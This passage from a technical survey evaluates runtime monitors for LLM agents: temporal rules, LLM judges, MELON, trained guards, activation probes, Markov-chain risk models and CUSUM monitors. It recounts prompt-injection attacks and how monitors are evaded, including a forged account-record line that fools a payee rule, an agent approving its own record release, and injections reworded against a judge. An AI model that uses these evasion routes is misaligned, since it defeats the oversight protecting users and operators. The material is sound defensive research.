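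The payee rule does depend on history. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the general rule on payments, and a similar rule on email recipients with the general rule on sending data. The recipient rule raises an alarm only when an address has not already appeared in a contact or participant field.

| Rule | AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
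| Any payment without approval | Bank | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee | Bank | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any data sent out without approval | Office | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | Office | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule cut false alarms in the bank nearly in half but lowered detection by about nine percentage points. The false-alarm comparison uses only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, of which the general rule flagged 11 and the payee rule 6. A pool of 700 harmless bank runs from many models gives firmer evidence. In that pool, the payee rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged. It could not have added any alarms, because it only narrows the general rule.

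The remaining false alarms come from legitimate payments to payees who had not yet appeared in the account data. The rule cannot distinguish a first payment to a new supplier from a payment to a thief. A deployed system would have to ask the user in those cases, which made up 24% of harmless bank runs.

An alarm also has to arrive in time. On the successful GPT-4o attacks, one of the five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. The early alarms came a median of one tool call ahead. On STAC, 11.8% of chains triggered an early alarm and 61.5% triggered one at the last step, which makes sense because every earlier call in those chains has to look harmless. An alarm at the last step can still prevent harm if the monitor checks the call before the tool runs.

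The 52.4% figure probably overstates how well the rules predict attacks. The rules flag types of action, so a payment the user wanted may set off an early alarm before an attack later in the same run. Blocking that payment would not necessarily stop the attack.

### When outsiders can write the history

The payee rule relies on the trace, and an outsider can write part of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues added one line naming the attacker's account to runs that the rule had flagged. When the line looked like an entry in an account record, the monitor treated the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of 403 bank runs. The same method defeated the recipient rule in 99.0% of 203 office runs. Mentioning the account in ordinary prose had no effect, because the software looked only for text in the format of a record. The attack can get past the monitor without misleading the agent's model.

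Kekatos and colleagues addressed this by counting a payee as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. The monitor therefore ignores the planted line, which answers no lookup. Trusting tool results and ignoring messages would not fix the problem, because an email also reaches the agent as a tool result. With the lookup rule, the success of the tested attack fell to zero in both sets of runs, while detection and false alarms did not change.

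The weak rule and the repaired rule therefore give the same results on runs without this attack. A developer who tested only detection and false alarms would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

The repair fails if an attacker can forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it. Even a genuine answer can contain facts that an outsider arranged. For example, the payee rule also counts people who have sent the user money, so a thief could become a known payee by first sending the user one cent. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions that would help, such as requiring explicit confirmation for a new payee and tying each approval to an exact payee and amount, but current benchmark logs lack the information needed to test them.

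### What the logs leave out

Explicit approvals appear in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections includes actual times, so nobody can use them to test a rule that consent expires after 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules only on logs they wrote themselves, where MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected one 48 hours after. Their test shows that the rule works as written, but it doesn't measure how often the rule would catch a real attack.

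They propose logging twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and the level of trust. Some of these would help with attacks that the five rules handle badly. If the log showed how many copies of a file existed before and after each step, a rule could stop an agent from deleting the last copy of the patent application in the STAC example.

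An approval field is useless if users never get a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where users write about seven messages per run and the policy requires agents to get confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of those runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the change, compared with 0.6% for STAC. Agent logs can therefore contain usable approvals, but τ-bench does not label attacks, so these runs can't be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

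### Speed and coverage

Running the rules takes very little computing power. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second in these tests and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory. AgentSpec takes a few milliseconds to evaluate a rule, while the agents in its tests took 10 to 25 seconds per run on average. Writing the rules and dealing with false alarms are larger burdens.

In a companion study, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) used rules to block calls before they took effect. Their agent plans simulated medical evacuations, and the monitor tries each call on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. The checks took about 5 microseconds per event. A comparison system that judged each call without its history missed six of nine attacks and raised false alarms on three of nine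 harmless runs. Rules about order and timing alone stopped only two of the attacks, but adding rules about location and a check of the text stopped all nine with no false alarms. The researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, so attacks designed by other people might succeed more often.

In 400 further simulated missions, a simple planner without the monitor broke a rule 77% of the time and always delivered the patient's record. With the monitor, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the other 15%, there was no permitted route to delivery.

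These tests also exposed two gaps in the monitor's coverage. First, three tools that could create or copy a patient's record bypassed the check on where records may go, so an agent could use one of them to reach a forbidden result. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues closed this gap and added a test that tries every such tool. Second, the agent could use the tool for granting approvals to approve its own release of a record. The monitor now records who performed each action and accepts approvals only from someone other than the agent.

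## How can a model judge a trajectory?

Rules about types of action miss harmful text, such as the bad advice in R-Judge, but a language model can read it. The model can also compare a payment with the user's request and with the email that supplied the account number, even if no rule covers that case. But its verdicts are less predictable than a rule's, and an attacker may have written part of what it reads.

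### Checking each step against the user's request

An injected instruction can look harmless. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to prepare one dish on a menu. A line in the menu's footer tells assistants to describe and price every other dish. This isn't dangerous, but the user didn't ask for it. The paper's defence, Task Shield, therefore checks whether a step serves the user's goals rather than whether it is harmful.

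Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. Instructions in the user's messages become the list of goals. The model scores each instruction from the agent or a tool between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each goal, and Task Shield adds up the scores. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user wants to share the project budget, searching recent files gets a medium score because the search may not find the budget.

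If the total score is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned, blocks the tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals, so the agent can try something else. When the misaligned instruction is in a tool's result, the agent receives the result with the warning attached. The threshold is lenient because any positive score lets a step through. Tasks in which the user hands over control are also hard to judge. If the user says "complete my to-do list", every entry on the list serves the user's goal, presumably including one that an attacker has added.

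On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield lowered the success rate of the strongest attack text from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed more user tasks under attack, 69.8% instead of 50.1%. Most of the remaining successful attacks were in the simulated bank, where the success rate was 6.3%. Jia and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. When there was no attack, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks with Task Shield and 69.1% without it, so false alarms can't have done much damage. They could still have been common, because an agent that receives a mistaken warning may retry and succeed. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, with attack texts that nobody had adapted to Task Shield.

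LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of guardrails for agents, includes a similar check. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation, a language model receives a few worked examples and compares the whole trace, including the agent's written reasoning, with the user's stated objective. Reading the reasoning can give an earlier warning than reading tool calls. In an example from Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, a travel-planning agent reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. The check stops the task when the agent starts summarising the chat history, before it has prepared the outgoing request.

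*Cybersecurity for Agents* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that the alignment check detected 83% of attacks on a private Meta dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Suppose those rates hold per run and one run in a thousand is under attack. Out of 100,000 runs, the check would catch 83 of the 100 attacks and raise about 2,500 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. LlamaFirewall as a whole cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that figure combines the effects of the alignment check and a small classifier that scans incoming text. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls the alignment checks "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

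OpenAI offers a guardrail that checks each tool call before it runs and each result afterwards. *Prompt Injection Detection*, its documentation, reports results on 1,000 synthetic traces, half of which contain a misaligned step. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, detected 98.6% of the misaligned traces, while the smaller GPT-4.1 nano detected none. The published examples are easy. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also opens the user's bank accounts. A diverted bill payment is harder to recognise, because the user did ask for a payment.

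### Running the agent again without its task

When an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends mostly on the text it has just read and very little on what the user asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, write this as

P(A | T, H, O) ≈ P(A | O)

where A is the next action, T the user's task, H the agent's earlier actions and O the tool results, including the injected text. In a harmless run, the action is much more likely with the task than without it. MELON tests the difference by hiding the task and checking whether the model still produces the same tool call.

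Suppose the bill-paying assistant has read an email telling it to send money to a stranger. MELON does the following at each step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call, which the harness holds back.
2. The same model receives all the tool results so far in one block, with a neutral request in place of the user's. The request is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores any tool calls that this masked run produces.
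4. It turns the held call into a vector and compares it with every stored call. A similarity above 0.8 raises an alarm and ends the run.

Both runs produce the transfer to the stranger, so the calls match. If the bill contains no instructions, the masked run only writes a summary, so the legitimate payment has no match. MELON has to keep the stored calls because the agent may pay the bill first and the stranger later, while the masked run pays the stranger immediately. It raises an alarm only when calls match, since many injections trigger calls in the masked run but fail to divert the real one.

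Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 security cases with four styles of attack text. With GPT-4o, the average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 0.24%, and for the strongest style it fell from 51.0% to 0.95%. MELON raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks (9.3%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. That is a fair reason to warn the user, but the assistant will still refuse to work through a list that the user wrote.

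Users lose more completed tasks than the false-alarm rate suggests. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Under the strongest attack it fell from 54.1% to 32.9%, because an alarm ends the user's task along with the attacker's. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested MELON with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same pattern. Attacks succeeded in 0.16% of cases, but the agent completed 43.8% of user tasks under attack, compared with 81.7% without a defence.

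Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. Nearly three quarters reached their goal through the agent's reply to the user, for example by recommending an expensive purchase, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the real run used information it had already retrieved while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match.

The paper's title calls the defence provable, but the proof is for a version that uses many different neutral requests and averages the results. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for hijacked ones, the threshold is 0.5, and there are 100 neutral requests, then the chance of an error is at most e^(−2 × 100 × 0.2²), or about 0.03%. This bound holds only if the 100 masked runs err independently, which is doubtful because they share a model and tool results. This version would also need 100 extra model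 calls at every step.

### Training a guard model on labelled runs

Task Shield and MELON use general-purpose models without further training. A developer can instead train a guard model on runs labelled safe or unsafe. Guard models for chat, such as Llama Guard, classify the last message of a conversation. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guard model that labels the whole run. It defines a run as unsafe if and only if at least one step is unsafe, where a step is an action and what the agent observes afterwards.

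That definition can cover chains in which every step looks harmless on its own, if the guard judges each step in light of the earlier ones. The guard has to do this to recognise that deleting the archived patent application is unsafe.

AgentDoG also labels each unsafe run by where the risk came from (8 categories), how the agent failed (14) and what harm followed (10). An auditor might read "injected text in an email, payment without confirmation, financial loss", which is more useful than "unsafe" alone.

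The training runs are synthetic. A planning model receives one category from each list, a set of tools and the intended outcome, then plans a task with a point where the risk enters. Other models simulate the user, the agent and the tools. In the safe version of a run, the agent detects the threat and deals with it. Without these examples, a guard could learn to recognise attack texts but not whether the agent followed them. The pipeline produced more than 100,000 runs, of which about 52% passed quality checks.

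ATBench, the accompanying test set, has 250 safe and 250 unsafe runs with an average of nine turns. The runs come from the same pipeline as the training data but use none of the same tools. Four language models from different companies labelled each run, and all four agreed on whether it was safe in 273 cases. People checked a fifth of those and found no mistakes, though with a sample that small, the error rate across the 273 could still be nearly 5%. Two experts independently reviewed each of the 227 disputed runs, and a third settled disagreements.

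*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) expanded ATBench to 1,000 runs and added 500 runs each for OpenClaw and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The new guard's developers trained it on only about 1,000 examples, which they selected by estimating each example's influence on the result. They report that versions with at most 8 billion parameters achieve accuracy comparable to GPT-5.4's. As a live guardrail for OpenClaw, the guard checks the run just before the agent delivers its final answer, so it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

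### Reading a verdict from internal states

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter version and two chat guards on six collections of agent runs. They report *macro-F1*, a score that accounts for how rare unsafe runs are. For unsafe runs, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

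Macro-F1 is the average of this score for unsafe runs and the equivalent score for safe runs. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are unsafe and a guard calls every run safe. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 95% for safe runs and 0% for unsafe ones, so its macro-F1 is 47%. If half the runs were unsafe, the same guard's macro-F1 would be 33%. A guard that always gives the same verdict cannot exceed 50% macro-F1.

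AgentDoG averaged 62.3%, the best of the three, but it scored between 43% and 49% on three of the six collections. A guard that gives every trajectory the same verdict can score in that range. Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a guard missed attacks or raised false alarms.

Jiao and Anderson suspected that models represent more about safety than their verdicts show. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Jiao and Anderson collected pairs of runs in which every message and the final tool call were identical. The runs differed only in the description of the called tool, which lacked some information in the unsafe run. The guard models' own scores ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. The researchers then averaged the difference between the activations of unsafe and safe runs to get a direction, and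 ranked runs by how far their activations lay along it. This ordered up to 94% of pairs correctly with activations from the guard models, and up to 98% with activations from general-purpose models. The ranking correctly fell to near chance when they made the same change to a tool the agent never called.

They repeated the exercise with pairs in which one run contained openly harmful content, and the guards' own scores ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly. The direction for harmful content was almost perpendicular to the one for unsafe tool use. Their cosine similarity was close to 0 in most layers of two general-purpose models, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because directions estimated from two separate halves of the same kind of pairs had similarities of 0.81 and 0.87. A direction learned from one kind of risk also ranked the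 other kind less accurately.

So a guard that is good at recognising harmful content may be poor at recognising misused tools, and training data for one shouldn't be counted as covering the other. However, the pairs represent only one kind of tool misuse, so they can't show whether, for example, a payment made without the user's permission lies in the same direction as a call to a poorly described tool.

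Jiao and Anderson then built a detector called TACIT. It passes the trace through an ordinary language model, leaves that model unchanged, and trains a small classifier on the activations. The simplest version is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number from one layer by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Refined versions average several probes or combine several layers. TACIT reads the activations of this model, not the agent's, so it can monitor an agent whose internals are inaccessible.

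| Collection | AgentDoG-4B | Linear probe | Multi-layer version | Multi-layer version, collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 77.5 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 48.2 | 65.1 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Mean | 62.3 | 80.7 | 86.2 | 65.7 |

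The scores are macro-F1 in percent, and the probes use the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B. The rise from 62.3 to 80.7, and to 86.2 with the multi-layer version, is large, but the probes had trained on other runs from the same six collections and AgentDoG had not. Each score in the last column comes from a detector trained on the other five collections. These scores average 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG on the same runs. Leaving ATBench out of training lowered the score on it from 94.5 to 58.7. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from training on runs that were made and labelled in the same way as the test runs, and an operator with a new kind of agent should expect scores closer to those in the last column.

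Fully fine-tuning the same model on the same data gave 84.2, so using internal states instead of ordinary fine-tuning accounts for little of the accuracy. But the linear probe has 5,121 trainable parameters instead of billions and took about a sixth of the training time. TACIT also produces no text, so it reaches a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for the chat guard Qwen3Guard.

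### Why long runs are hard to judge

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns that can make relevant evidence hard to recognise in a long trajectory. Evidence is *sparse* when there are only a few relevant lines among pages of ordinary text, such as a few lines about faking a fever in a long medical discussion. It is *delayed* when an early cue makes sense only after a much later request. It is *compositional* when parts that are tolerable separately are harmful together, as when exaggerated claims about a product, a misleading advertisement and a plan to send it to consumers amount to deception.

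A guard that reads only the latest steps will miss early cues. MAGE, an earlier system, keeps written notes on possible risks and updates them as the run proceeds. But it has to select what to record before it is clear what will matter. For example, if the notes omit an account number that arrived at step four, they can't be used to check the payment at step forty.

TRACE reads the whole run before summarising it. Its first part, the Compressor, is a language model that receives the run followed by 16 special inputs whose values it learned in training. The model can connect each of these inputs to any part of the run, and its activations at those 16 positions serve as the summary. The second part, the Reader, receives the complete run again with the summary at the end, and a small classifier gives the probability that the run is unsafe. Because the Reader receives the original text, it can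 still use details missing from the summary. Both parts train together using only a safe or unsafe label for each run.

With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, TRACE judged 91.6% of runs in ASSEBench correctly, compared with 83.1% for MAGE and 80.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its detection rate was 87.2%, compared with 80.9% for MAGE. On R-Judge, where runs are short, TRACE's accuracy was 93.4% and MAGE's was 92.6%, a gap smaller than MAGE's variation between training runs. Hong and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates.

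A separate test of length used LongSafety, a benchmark of long conversations. As the context grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, the share of safe outcomes fell from 79% to 76% with TRACE and from 78% to 55% with MAGE. With fine-tuning alone, it fell below 50%. The results are encouraging for the problem of diluted evidence, but the published cases are about documents and advice, and a run with hundreds of tool calls may dilute evidence in other ways.

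TRACE also needs a finished run, and Hong and colleagues leave runs in progress to future work. A live monitor has to judge each partial run before the next action. If it rereads the run so far at each of 50 steps, it processes 1,275 steps instead of 50, unless it can reuse earlier computations. It also has to give a verdict at step four, before the later evidence exists. People can't read TRACE's 16-part summary, so an auditor who disagrees with a verdict has no explanation to examine.

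### When to call the judge

Judging every step is slow. The median check in OpenAI's guardrail took between 1.2 and 5.9 seconds, depending on the model. With the default model at about 1.5 seconds, two checks on each of 18 tool calls would add 53 seconds to a run if done one after another. MELON can save time by running its masked copy in parallel, but it still needs about twice as many model calls.

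Many steps don't need a judge. If the user asks to transfer 50 euros to a saved payee and the agent proposes exactly that, ordinary software can confirm the match. In Liang and colleagues' system, SIEVE, a language model draws up a graph of expected tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. For each argument, the graph records a fixed value from the user's request, a particular field in an earlier tool's result, or just which result should contain the value. If a proposed call fits one place in the graph and every value matches, it runs without further checks. SIEVE sends all other calls to a judge, including those that depart from the plan, because an agent may have good reasons to change course.

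The judge's opinion then enters a score:

score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Only the first term requires a call to the judge, which estimates how necessary the action is for the user's task. SIEVE approves the action if the score is 0.8 or above, blocks it if the score is 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between. Suppose a money transfer has the maximum risk of 1, a relevance of 0.8 and a source reliability of 0.5. If the judge rates its necessity at 1, the score is 0.83 and the transfer goes ahead. If the judge rates it at 0.9, the score is 0.76 and the user has to confirm. An action with a necessity of 1 always scores at least 0.7, so the other terms can never cause SIEVE to block it.

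Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a version that sent every monitored action to the judge. On harmless tasks from AgentLure, a benchmark in which agents must work out what to do from emails, documents and similar sources, selective checking reduced judge calls from 3.6 to 2.05 per task. Time per task fell by about a quarter. Total text processed fell by only 11.5%, because the agent's own work and the graph required the same amount in both versions. Both versions completed 97.5% of the tasks. The comparison included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether skipping the judge caused SIEVE to miss any.

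The fast check confirms that an account number came from the expected field of the invoice, but not that the invoice is genuine. An attacker who has altered that field could get a payment approved without the judge checking it.

Overall, SIEVE lowered attack success on AgentLure from 33.1% to 5.9%. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V3.1, it lowered the rate from 12.0% to 0.34%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. MELON stopped slightly more attacks in the same test, but the agent completed only 72.2% of harmless tasks.

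A judge can also be misled by what it reads. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. Their experiments also used the same model as judge and agent, so text that misled one might well mislead the other. To test this danger, Liang and colleagues gave an attacking model SIEVE's scoring method and decision history, and had it reword each injection once to make the harmful action seem necessary. Attack success rose from 5.9% to 7.5% (19 to 24 of 320 cases). An attacker who could keep rewording and retrying would probably do better.

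Better reasoning by the judge would not have stopped the original 19 attacks. In each, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had changed the item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and the judge approved. The original text appeared nowhere in the trace, and Liang and colleagues point out that even the user might not have recognised the substitution. To detect it, the system would need an authenticated copy of the event or other evidence from outside the run.

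## How can past runs show that a new run is going wrong?

Records of earlier runs can show how often runs that reached a certain point went on to cause harm. They can also show what ordinary runs look like, so that a monitor can flag a run that differs from them. Both uses depend on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

### The chance that a run ends badly

Suppose an operator has many records of an office assistant that sometimes leaks private data. While the assistant works, it either has or has not read private data. Its run ends when it leaks the data or finishes the task. The operator counts how often each state followed each other state and estimates these probabilities for the next step:

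| Current state | No private data read | Private data read | Leak | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private data read | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Private data read | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

This is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. "Leak" and "finished" are *absorbing* states, because a run that reaches one of them stays there. The following formula gives the chance of ending in each:

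B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

Q contains the probabilities of moving between the two working states (the first two columns of numbers), and R contains the probabilities of moving from a working state to an ending (the last two). I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of (I − Q)⁻¹ give the average number of steps a run spends in each working state before it ends.

Once an assistant has read private data, it spends an average of 1/0.3, or 3.33, steps in that state. Each step has a 0.1 chance of a leak, so the total chance is 1/3. An assistant that has not yet read private data will spend an average of 1.67 steps in that state later, so its chance of a leak is 1/6. A monitor that intervenes when the chance exceeds 25% would therefore let the run start, then intervene once the assistant reads private data, before anything leaks. The operator can also calculate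 the chance over a shorter period, such as the five steps after the assistant reads private data, when it is about 28%.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor on this idea. An expert first chooses yes/no questions about the situation, which for a household agent might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. To estimate how likely each move between states is, ProbGuard counts the moves in recorded runs. It adds one to the count of every possible move so that those missing from the records don't get a probability of zero. If the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

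Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the run | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

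The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but in about 87% of runs the agent neither caused harm nor finished its task. Warnings worked much better, allowing about as many completed tasks as the most lenient stopping rule with half as many unsafe runs.

ProbGuard can also monitor systems without a language model. In tests on the driving software Apollo, a 30% threshold produced no false alarms on safe drives and warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. In three of the seven scenarios, however, the warning came less than a second before. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the longest warning to 38.7 seconds, but the false-alarm rate rose to 100%.

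Thirty runs per task is a small sample. The developers calculated that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an estimate within 10 percentage points of the true probability. Even that many runs would not fix errors caused by badly chosen states. If a state records that the assistant has read private data but not that an email told it to forward the data, the model gives the same probability for runs with and without the malicious email.

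### How much the type of task explains

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies the same mathematics to office and technical tasks. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules assign each state one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The recorded data sensitivity and tool power never decrease, so the state retains some of the history that a Markov chain would otherwise leave out.

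Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and used 285 of them to estimate the monitor's probabilities. On the other 72, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged one action at a time detected 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it the three latest actions increased both rates. The researchers did not test a language model that read the whole run.

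Knowing the type of task may explain most of the monitor's success. All of the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% of debugging runs and 4% of system administration runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run and no others would detect 96.8% of violations across all 357 runs, with a false-alarm rate of 11.7%, almost exactly the monitor's results. The monitor has the same information because it uses a separate chain for each type of task, so it's unclear how much the chains themselves add.

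The labels also probably overstate the danger of communication tasks, because they record which tool the agent called but not what it sent. An agent that removed all private details from a summary before emailing it could still count as a violator.

Mixing types of task can make a chain misleading. In the chain for all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the "critical" level. Mild states occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. Within each type of task, a violation was more likely at higher risk levels.

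Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This result depends on their chain having no "finished" state. In the office example, removing "finished" and dividing its probability among the other outcomes would make the chance of a leak 100% from either starting state. They acknowledge that real agents finish, so their monitor predicts violations only over a limited number of steps.

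### Small deviations that add up

A Markov chain can detect only dangers that its states represent. In some failing runs, the agent writes somewhat longer messages, gets a few more errors and repeats itself a little, but no single step is unusual enough to justify an alarm.

A running sum can detect such a shift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring to the statistician E. S. Page, whose method from 1954 goes by the name CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each step, the monitor calculates

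S = max(0, S + z − κ)

where the S on the right is the previous sum, z is how far the current step lies above normal in standard deviations, and κ is a fixed allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm limit is 4, and every step is 1.2 standard deviations above normal. The sum grows by 0.7 each time: 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, 4.2. The sixth step raises the alarm. A monitor that waits for a single step of 3 standard deviations would never raise one.

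In a healthy run, z averages zero, so the allowance brings the sum back down. One odd step with a z of 3 adds 2.5 to the sum, and five normal steps remove it. The disadvantage is the delay, since a harmful payment at step three of the example would go through before the alarm at step six.

CUSUM counts steps, so it works the same way whether a step takes a second or an hour. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that many monitors in production use moving averages that fade with clock time, and that these can fail when an agent works at a different pace from the one engineers expected. Suppose an observation loses half its weight every minute. If an agent acts once a second, an observation from ten steps ago still has 89% of its weight. If it acts every ten minutes, even the previous step's observation has only 0.1%, so small deviations don't accumulate.

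### Which failures a running sum catches

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on 2,823 agent runs, 770 of which used real tools. The agents ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or small open-weight Qwen and Llama models. Dubey introduced most of the failures deliberately, and so could measure how soon after a failure began the monitor raised an alarm.

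At each step, software records three groups of numbers that describe the text, how certain the model was of its words, and the action, including the tool and any error. A small neural network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's numbers, and the monitor converts the prediction error into z. The monitor keeps a separate running sum for each group because averaging over all the numbers would hide a change in only a few. It raises an alarm when the largest sum passes a limit, typically one that 5% of healthy runs would exceed. Each step takes less than a millisecond to check.

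Detection varied widely by type of failure and between the nine collections of runs that Dubey compared:

| Failure | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| One tool error leading to others | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Badly formed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in the agent's behaviour but often misses wrong information that leaves that behaviour unchanged. Adding nine measurements of content, such as how well a search result matches the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. On ATBench, the collection of safe and unsafe runs that accompanies AgentDoG, the original monitor detected 50.8% of runs in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 3.8% of those with inaccurate information.

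None of the monitors of this kind that Dubey tested detected slow drift away from the goal, which is surprising because running sums are meant to detect slow changes. They probably missed it because each step still follows predictably from the one before, so there is almost no prediction error to add up.

### Moving a monitor to another model

Dubey uses *AUROC* to measure how well a monitor's scores separate failed runs from healthy ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A monitor fitted to Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of only 0.527 when Dubey moved it to Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools, and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885.

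*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in long dialogues. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. This was partly because the rule was designed to collect so much initial data that it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the drift began at turn 34.

The alarm limit may not work on new data, even if the scores still rank runs usefully. Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by other researchers, and got an AUROC of 0.745. But with the limit set for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would catch. In 61% of the failed runs, there were at most three steps after the failure began, so the sum had little time to grow.

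The monitor also detected natural failures poorly. Of 30 runs with the model set to give more varied answers, 11 failed without any interference. The agent stopped without an answer in seven, invented a count in three, and gave an answer its sources didn't support in one. The monitor caught one of the three invented counts and ranked failed runs against healthy ones no better than chance. Even after recalibration for this setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checked whether the final step contained an answer caught all seven runs that stopped without one, with no false alarms.

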